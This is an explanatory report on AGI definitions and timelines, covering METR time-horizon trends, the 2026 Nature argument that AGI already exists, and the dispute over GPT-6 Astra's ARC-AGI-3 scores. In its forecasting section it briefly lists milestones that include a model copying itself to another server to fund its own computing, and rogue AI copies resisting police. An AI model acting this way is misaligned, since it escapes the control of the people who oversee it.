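In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He also complained that people discussing timelines often have different events in mind.

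### Measurements beyond 16 hours

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, a problem that already affected Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon and says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working month in October 2027 starting from 5.3 hours, or in July 2026 starting from 66 hours.

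Cotra's own forecast shows how quickly an extrapolation can go wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. She had deliberately allowed for growth faster than the long-run trend, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she felt her forecast was much too conservative.

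The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short. At four months per doubling, that would move each forecast date by about five months.

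Doublings in task length may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth up to 30 minutes may therefore be a poor guide to later growth. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which gives more support to extrapolating from recent models, but nobody yet knows whether that pattern holds for tasks that take a working year.

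METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It published the results on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

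### Software and other work

The longest horizons come from tasks that suit AI. METR's main set consists of self-contained problems with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Developers can train models on such problems by rewarding correct solutions, which is much harder to do for tasks such as choosing a research question or calming an angry customer.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers activities other than software development, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundredth of the one for software, it must double about 6.6 times to reach software's current level. That would take more than two years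 if it doubles every four months, or almost four years if it doubles every seven. A definition that requires most cognitive tasks, as t-AGI does, therefore gives a later date than the software trend alone.

Real work is harder for AI even within software companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach 48 hours by October, at least 12 times what OpenAI observed. Success also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

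Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data discredit METR extrapolations and the forecasts that rely on them. He is right that the horizons for real work are far shorter. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

The horizon appears to grow faster when measured at lower success rates. In October, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). By that comparison, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. The trend in real work might therefore resemble METR's long-run trend from a much lower starting point, with reliability lagging behind.

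Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on the group's own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two that led Epoch's index of general capability, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### No trend for companionship

No one has measured a comparable trend for companionship, and METR's method would be hard to adapt. Being good company has no natural completion time for a skilled person, and a program can't check whether the result is correct.

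Even the length of the task is unclear. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could divide them up and work in parallel. By the same rule, six months of nightly half-hour chats might be a half-hour task done about 180 times. The task is longer only to the extent that each chat depends on the earlier ones, as it would with a companion like Samantha in *Her*.

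A forecaster could start measuring a trend by having people use each year's best AI companion for six months and rate it against a close friend. Estimating a rate of improvement would take several years of results. Until someone collects them, a forecast for AGI defined as a companion rests on judgement, and a fast doubling time for software tasks is not a reason to expect it in 2027 or 2028.

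## The 2026 argument in Nature that AGI already exists

Anyone who extends a trend to predict when AGI will arrive assumes that it hasn't arrived yet. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that current large language models already have general intelligence, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist. Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran Turing tests with Jones.

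### The argument in five steps

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. It does not have to be perfect, master every field, work as a human mind does or surpass people.
3. People judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and they should judge machines the same way.
4. Current language models show the relevant behaviour in many fields.
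5. The best explanation of that behaviour is that the models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues explain step 1 in terms of breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. They start from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They set no exact threshold, which they think would be "inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

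Step 2 removes several common reasons for denying that AGI already exists. A definition that required perfection or expertise in everything would exclude every human. Chen told Johnson, who described the work for the University of California, that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. Chen would compare a model with an individual person, a lower standard than a score of 100% on Hendrycks's ten abilities.

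For step 4, the comment sorts the evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | What a system has to do | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Read and write at a basic level and hold an adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Win gold medals at olympiads, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters | Yes |
| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

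Chen and colleagues do not require AGI to make a revolutionary breakthrough, because few people ever make one. GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time in a five-minute Turing test, but that result belongs to their lowest tier of evidence, and their case for AGI does not rest on it alone.

### Parrots, oracles and chess masters

The comment replies to ten objections. The best known is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. The expert tier is evidence against this, since olympiads set new problems every year. One commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (*Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026) still thought that models only interpolate, meaning that they fill the gaps between examples they have seen, but he added that most human work, including most science, is interpolation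 too. Another commenter doubted that anyone could tell interpolation from going beyond the examples, because almost any new input to a large network lies outside them in some respect. The parrot objection would be stronger if critics named a kind of new problem that ordinary people solve and models do not.

Other critics say that models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things work. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. By that standard, a system that can predict where the water in a glass would go if someone tilted the table has a world model of glasses and tables. This reply will not persuade people who think understanding takes more than correct answers. Ali Hasan complained on Daily Nous that it ignores John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions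 in Chinese by following written rules and understands none of it.

The reply at least makes the objection testable. Gary Smith, a statistician, asks models to draw a possum and label five body parts. According to a commenter on Leiter Reports, they draw the animal well but attach the labels almost at random, so "ear" might point to a foot. A second commenter blamed the way developers join vision systems to language models, and expected models to pass within one to three years.

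Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models lack a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They argue that people would also consider an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, so the demand for a body is an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story found this odd because their own definition is anthropocentric. It refers to the tasks a human can do, and some of those involve moving. They could answer that movement isn't a cognitive task, but then the result depends on which tasks count as cognitive. Will Conner added that a body matters to many critics because it lets a creature act and learn from what happens next, which Hawking had done all his life.

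The comment concedes that models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted. It compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. It argues that such an oracle would be intelligent, so intelligence does not require autonomy. Conner replied that *general* intelligence might still require it, if a general system has to form new goals in new situations. Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means, since an oracle could count as AGI on Google DeepMind's levels but not under OpenAI's charter.

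The comment's weakest reply is to the objection that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true once both have reached the standard, but many cognitive tasks consist of learning something new, such as an unfamiliar filing system within a few days, and a slow learner will fail them. Slow learning therefore counts against a system even under the comment's own definition, unless the model can learn what it needs from the instructions it is given. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, would reject the chess example altogether.

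### What behaviour can prove

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) criticizes both the definition in step 1 and the inference in step 5. He says the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just tasks that require intelligence, and too broad because an imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold rather than pyrite. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He thinks skill at mathematics or science follows from that ability but isn't the same thing.

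Feser then argues that no behaviour could show that a computer has this ability, because computers respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic. The audience knows that the magician uses sleight of hand, so it can conclude that the trick is not real magic, however good it is, without weighing rival explanations of the evidence.

The comparison assumes what Feser needs to prove. People know that sleight of hand cannot amount to magic, but they disagree about whether processing symbols can amount to reasoning. A reader of his blog asked how people come to grasp meaning, since they too learn language from physical signals such as sounds and gestures. Another asked him to name something computers will never be able to do because they lack intelligence. His post names no such thing and allows that further work may make the simulation more convincing,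 so his objection is of little use to a forecaster. If he is right, AGI may never arrive, but machines that only simulate reasoning could still put accountants out of work.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to the equal treatment of people and machines in step 3. He writes that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. He argues that this mechanism explains what the models do without any appeal to intelligence, so researchers would need to find behaviour that it cannot fully explain to establish AGI.

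It is hard to see how any computer could meet that standard, since whatever a program does follows from its mechanism, yet Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. The standard would also mean that if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, human behaviour would no longer be evidence of intelligence. Engineers also know less than he implies. They know how they trained a model, but Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful."

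The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case against step 3 in his comment on Daily Nous. He points out, as Ned Block did, that a big enough look-up table could produce the right answers with no intelligence. He then argues that anyone judging a performance should use everything they know about where it came from. For example, a glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent years making things that look like fruit.

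How a system was made affects what its behaviour proves. A model trained on law exams may pass one without the related skills a person who passed would probably have. But this only means a machine has to pass more varied tests than a person to justify the same conclusion. Maudlin goes further and says that good output alone could never be enough.

### Whether the models are general

Other critics attack step 4. They accept that behaviour matters but deny that it shows generality. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions and that developers train models to do well on them. The paper recalls a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen before, though nobody concluded from this that pigeons could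 reason flexibly.

Their best evidence comes from a comparison of how people and models rate the reliability of news sources. The models often agreed with people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently even when the researchers had flagged the uncertainty. Because this is a difference in behaviour, Chen and colleagues cannot dismiss the objection as a prejudice about how minds have to work.

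Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is weaker evidence, because companies may be slow to adopt a capable machine. They add that models struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and check their work. OpenAI's figures for its own research agents suggest that this was still partly true in October 2026. The expert tier includes competent practical reasoning, for which there is much less evidence than for olympiad mathematics.

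In *Turing cycles* (2026), the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects mainly to the question. He grants that the best systems do many of the clever things people do and are not limited to one kind of problem. But the *Nature* comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which Magnus thinks implies much more. He says people needed the second term only because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all machine learning, and that they now often use it to mean superintelligence. A reader told that AGI exists may imagine Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Someone could accept all five steps of the argument and still agree with Magnus's objection to how the conclusion is worded.

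He also objects to "human-level", because human intelligence is a mix of abilities with no single level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, similarly reject the idea that AI advances along a single scale towards the human level. They expect it to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. On that view, a simple yes or no can't adequately answer whether AI has human-level intelligence.

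### The same claim in 2023

More than two years earlier, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that AGI had arrived. In 2023 the leading models still made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. They admitted these flaws but said the models already had the most important part of AGI, its generality. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it to do almost any calculation.

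They found generality in five respects:

- *Topics*: the models had learned from text on anything people write about online.
- *Tasks*: one model could summarise, translate, answer questions and write stories.
- *Modalities*: some models handled images, sound or video as well as text.
- *Languages*: they could converse in dozens of languages, and translate between pairs for which they had seen no translations.
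- *Instructability*: they could do a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt.

The 2026 *Nature* paper gave instructability the most weight because it lets a model do tasks that its designers never imagined, while a narrow program does only what its engineers trained it for.

Their claim is weaker than the one in Nature. They said the models were competent at nearly any information task people can do, if someone could pose it in ordinary language and measure the result. They did not claim expert performance, and they wrote that the models were not qualified to be doctors or lawyers even though the models could pass the exams. The measurement condition also excludes a lot, including most of what Samantha does for Theodore in *Her*.

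Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspected that people refused to call the models AGI for reasons that had little to do with the evidence, such as loyalty to a rival theory, a belief that humans are special, or worry about the economy. Some critics may have had such motives, but their criticisms could still be right. More usefully, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguished *prescriptive* criticisms from *empirical* ones. Critics make a prescriptive criticism when they claim that a system must be built in a certain way to count as AGI, however well it performs. They make an empirical criticism when they claim that a certain method will not work, and a system that uses the method and passes a good test refutes that claim. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rejected prescriptive criticisms and said that critics who think passing a test is not enough should change the test.

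### What AGI meant around 2010

Records from around 2010 only partly support what defenders of both claims often say, which is that critics keep raising the standard for AGI and that anyone shown a 2026 model in 2010 would have called it AGI.

Researchers had no agreed definition of AGI to change. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin wrote in their 2007 edited book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that general intelligence did not mean exactly the same thing to all researchers. Two years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave dates for four milestones, which included passing a Turing test and doing Nobel-quality science. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports a median date of 2040 for the Turing test. The respondents apparently agreed on little about the order of the milestones, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others. Some of them seem to have thought passing a Turing test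 was at least as hard as doing Nobel-quality science, and a machine that passed would have impressed them more than it impresses critics now.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), from an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists four possible tests in what its author took to be increasing order of difficulty:

1. Fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that includes sound and images.
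2. Make coffee in an unfamiliar house.
3. Enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree.
4. Do the jobs that people are paid to do, which is Nils Nilsson's employment test.

The author preferred the employment test and expected to choose a new definition within 20 years, as AGI came closer. No published result shows a model meeting any of the four definitions in full. GPT-4.5's conversations were much shorter and in text only, and the models Epoch AI tried on its own work fell short of an employee's standard. Someone who used the employment test in 2013 can therefore say in 2026 that AGI has not arrived without having changed their standard.

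The post *AGI is Here*, from February 2026, gives four criteria for AGI that its author says he would probably have named in 2018. A system must think, plan, achieve goals, and be flexible enough to attempt most human tasks in a meaningful way. He judges that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 meet the first three and arguably the fourth, though they cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, and he calls them "minimum viable AGI". But he wrote the criteria down after using the models and may have remembered a version that fits them, so his account is less reliable than a document from 2018 would be.

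### When it is fair to change the test

In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They later warned that chess might have a trick to it, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. Deep Blue used such a trick. It could do nothing but play chess, so people had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence after that.

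IQ tests failed in a similar way. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a student's program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as number series, and guessed the answers to the rest. The program could do nothing else, so its score did not mean what a person's would.

In both cases, critics could show that the machine lacked the ability the test was supposed to reveal, without simply pointing out that it was a machine. A tougher Turing test is justified for the same reason, since judges mistook ELIZA for a person about as often as they did GPT-4o. Changing the test is evasion when the only thing wrong with the old one is that a machine has passed it. A critic who responds to a machine's olympiad gold medal by demanding a new theory of relativity has set a standard that almost nobody alive could meet. Critics can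 guard against the charge of evasion by saying in advance what result would change their minds.

Lasting memory is a harder case. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage, and many critics now say that an AGI must be able to keep what it learns. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compared the models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory, and did not think such deficits meant that someone lacked general intelligence. That is a fair objection to calling a forgetful machine unintelligent. But Goertzel wanted systems that could learn to solve new problems, and Nilsson wanted machines that could learn any of thousands of jobs. Someone who forgot each day's training by the next morning would struggle to learn a job, so the demand for memory follows from definitions that are about 20 years old.

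People who argue that AGI already exists can also shift its definition, by making it easier to meet. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen's group of this, saying that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that broad success on tests has replaced it. The charge is too strong, because many definitions were in use from the start. But the definition in Nature is easier to meet than Nilsson's, so it would be misleading to present the conclusion as the arrival of what he was waiting for.

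### Forecasting something that has already happened

If the argument in Nature is right, AGI has already arrived. Chen and colleagues give no exact date because they reject any sharp threshold. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would put the date in 2023 or earlier, while *AGI is Here* puts it in February 2026.

Accepting the argument changes no other forecast. A researcher could believe that AGI has existed since 2025 and still expect full automation of labour in 2116. The Metaculus questions would also stay open, since their criteria are specific tasks, such as passing a Loebner-style Turing test and assembling a model car, not expert opinion.

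Surveys that ask only about "AGI" would become harder to interpret. Suppose 100 forecasters give dates spread evenly from 2030 to 2070, with a median of 2050. Then 20 of them, also spread evenly, read the comment and decide that AGI already exists. The group's median moves five years earlier, to 2045, because that is when 30 of the remaining 80 will have expected AGI to arrive. Nobody has changed their mind about what machines will do or when.

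Forecasters who accept the argument need other names for the events they still want to predict. One reply to *AGI is Here* suggests four:

- a model that can copy itself to another server and earn enough money to pay for its own computing;
- a remote worker that can replace a junior office employee;
- an AI researcher good enough for a leading AI company to hire at junior level;
- a group of rogue copies that the police or security services would struggle to defeat.

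The commenter thought all four were probably similar in difficulty and that no model was near any of them, mainly because models could not yet handle very long tasks or keep learning. Another commenter compared AGI to a house, saying that it makes sense to ask which way the house is from across the city, but that someone standing in the yard needs to ask about particular rooms.

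## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, seven months after Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived, and within days the head of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed. Neither executive gave a definition or test, as the AGI Society pointed out, whereas Chen's group had explained what it meant by general intelligence. Anyone who wanted to check the executives' claims therefore had to choose a standard first.

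### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Some of Brockman's remarks were much stronger than others. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His clearest statement was a personal opinion: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that he did not declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf.

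His best argument concerns computer use, the ability to operate software through the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he explained that developers previously had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to control, and that many programs offered nothing to connect to. A model that can use the screen could in principle operate any of them. That greatly widens the range of work it can attempt, but doesn't show how well it does that work.

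In the same interview, before the launch, Brockman predicted that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about public opinion, so it could come true without a definition that everyone accepts. Brockman told reporters to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

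Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on social media a few days later that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is OpenAI's preferred supplier of computing power, so he had a commercial reason to praise the model. Earlier in 2026, Huang had defined AGI much more narrowly, as an agent that builds a billion-dollar business, even one that doesn't last. An agent could meet this definition with one app that became a fad and still be unable to keep the company's accounts. A highly capable system would never meet it if nobody asked the system to start a business.

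Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been tempted to call it an irrelevant marketing term, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. His view is compatible with Brockman's, since a vaguer term is easier to apply in good faith.

### Two scores on one test

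People most often cited Astra's performance on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 as evidence. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives 62.7%, and explains that the two results came from different harnesses, the software around the model during a test.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize could not read, and condensed long histories so that the model could reuse its earlier work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes the standard test as stripping out the model's memory after every move, which is slightly too strong because the notes remained.

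ARC Prize ran both versions at six settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores span 45 percentage points with the Standard harness but only three with the Provider Adapter. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helped Astra far more than reasoning more at each step.

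Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave the score as 98.6%, which became 99.9% at launch. Both scores appear in the table of ARC Prize's results, one for maximum effort and one for high, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the setting with the higher score. Two Stanford researchers saw the change as a sign of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with small changes in search of the highest score. Reporting the best of six results does make a model look better, but the lowest of the six was still 96.7%.

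Comparing scores from different harnesses is a more serious mistake. News reports contrasted Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet had made this mistake too, and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026), Nvidia got 100% by adding memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% without them. A near-perfect score can therefore depend heavily on the surrounding software.

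Which score matters depends on whether the definition applies to a model or to a whole system. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would test the whole system. The Provider Adapter also comes closer to the conditions the human players had, since they could remember their earlier moves. Brockman told Stratechery that it was a detail whether a system stored its memories in its weights or in a scratchpad, provided it could learn and adapt. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the test with the Standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that.

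Neither score is much evidence about lasting memory. For full marks, Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to remember a story two days later, which is different from keeping track of a game while playing it.

### Learning as efficiently as a person

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did very well on efficiency. ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public and found the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out people who gave up, so it was harder to beat than a typical player's performance would have been.

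ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more actions than people, even when it solved the games, but acknowledges that Astra did not fit that expectation.

Astra almost certainly cost more than human players. Its 99.9% run cost about $18,800, while ARC Prize paid its human players no more than about $18 per game on average, including the completion bonus. At that rate, Astra would have been cheaper than paying one person to attempt each game only if the test had more than 1,000 games. The difference in cost doesn't matter under Chollet's theory of intelligence, which measures efficiency by experience rather than money, but it would matter under a definition such as HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

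How Astra compares with people also depends on which people are counted. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the environments, but TechRepublic gives the average human tester's score as 48%. These figures can both be right if some but not all testers solved each environment. With the Provider Adapter, Astra would then be far better than the average tester and about as good as all the testers put together.

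Yet ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". The test's environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and skill at one kind of game can't show that a system could acquire every human skill. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not add this caveat after seeing Astra's result. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

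### Astra and paid work

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Games are weak evidence for that, but OpenAI also published results on office and computer tasks, which Business Standard set against the charter:

- On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.
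- On Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, Astra scored 59.3%.
- On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a business process with many steps, Astra scored 41.4%.

The results show progress towards autonomy, but not that Astra outperforms people, because none of these percentages compares it with human workers. Astra would be better than office staff if they scored 30% on AutomationBench under the same conditions, but much worse if they scored 90%. An employer would also need a cheap way to notice failures before trusting a system at this level with the whole process.

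OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is closer to the charter because it measures economically valuable work, but TechRepublic noticed that it was missing from the launch materials. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version covering 44 occupations. Astra ranked lower on that version than GPT-5.6 Sol had, according to Live Science. Both models scored 61 on the company's index of general ability.

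Astra improved eightfold on ARC-AGI-3 but, surprisingly, not at all on a broad index. This may be partly because it got worse at some things, including customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Losses in some areas can offset gains in others when scores are averaged.

The charter's definition also includes manual work, which these tests leave out. If manual work makes up 40% of all economically valuable work, a system confined to computers would have to outperform people at more than five sixths of the remaining 60% to exceed half of the total. Astra's published results are far from showing that it does.

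OpenAI also claimed in its launch material that Astra took 2 minutes 51 seconds to do a job search that would take a person five hours. That would make Astra about 105 times as fast, but only on a single task that OpenAI chose.

OpenAI also defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that this raises the questions of which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. The choice of tools matters in practice, since changing the harness moved Astra's score by more than 35 points.

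### The critics' standards

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His challenge resembles Shane Legg's test for minimal AGI, in which people search for ordinary tasks that the machine can't do. Walsh's claim is easy to check, although he didn't name a task. But a few such failures would count against Astra only if the definition of AGI requires all human abilities rather than most.

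Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is AGI either. Her reason is that no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good argument against Brockman's confidence, but it supports suspending judgement more than concluding that Astra isn't AGI, since that conclusion also requires a stable standard.

Gary Marcus, who rejected Huang's claim, cited as his standard a test of ten substantially different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Allowing two failures makes the test much easier to pass. A system with an independent 80% chance of completing each task would have a 68% chance of completing at least eight, but only an 11% chance of completing all ten. Failing a single obscure task, like the Atari game in the Metaculus question, would not by itself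 prevent a system from passing.

The AGI Society made the widest comparison, between Astra's results and the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. These tests include the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the society's table cites evidence from earlier GPT models rather than Astra. The society concludes that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities.

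It also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Within days of the executives' claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the solution and that Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

The table sets these standards beside those from earlier disputes.

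| Definition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 59.3% on office tasks and 41.4% on business processes, with no human comparison | Not shown |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on one kind of game | ARC Prize does not claim AGI |
| Walsh: matches all human cognitive capabilities | No single test covers them all | Walsh doubts it |
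| Marcus and Brundage: completes at least eight of ten set tasks | Marcus cited the test in reply to Huang | Not AGI, according to Marcus |
| Huang, earlier in 2026: builds a billion-dollar business, even briefly | His September claim specified no test | Not shown |
| Chen and colleagues: does almost all cognitive tasks that a human can | Older models had already convinced them | AGI existed before Astra |
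| Brockman: people decide for themselves | His own impression of the model | AGI, for Brockman |

Most of these people could accept every measurement of Astra and keep their verdicts. An experiment could most easily change Walsh's verdict, because he predicts what a search for simple failures would find.

### When a declaration had consequences

Brockman's opinion would have mattered much more a year earlier, when OpenAI could still have stripped Microsoft of valuable rights by declaring AGI. By September 2026, both the AGI clause and the panel meant to verify a declaration were gone.

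The reported $100 billion profit test would have made most of the argument about Astra irrelevant. A score on ARC-AGI-3 would have mattered only if it helped OpenAI sell its products, and judging whether a system was AGI would have required expertise in accounting more than in cognitive science.

Reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using it.

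He is right that OpenAI now risks little by making the claim, but its word would not have been more trustworthy under the old contract. OpenAI then had a reason to declare AGI early, because a declaration would have weakened Microsoft's position, and Microsoft had an equally strong reason to object. Removing the clause took away that motive, but OpenAI still has the ordinary motive of promoting a product.

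### Betting on an announcement

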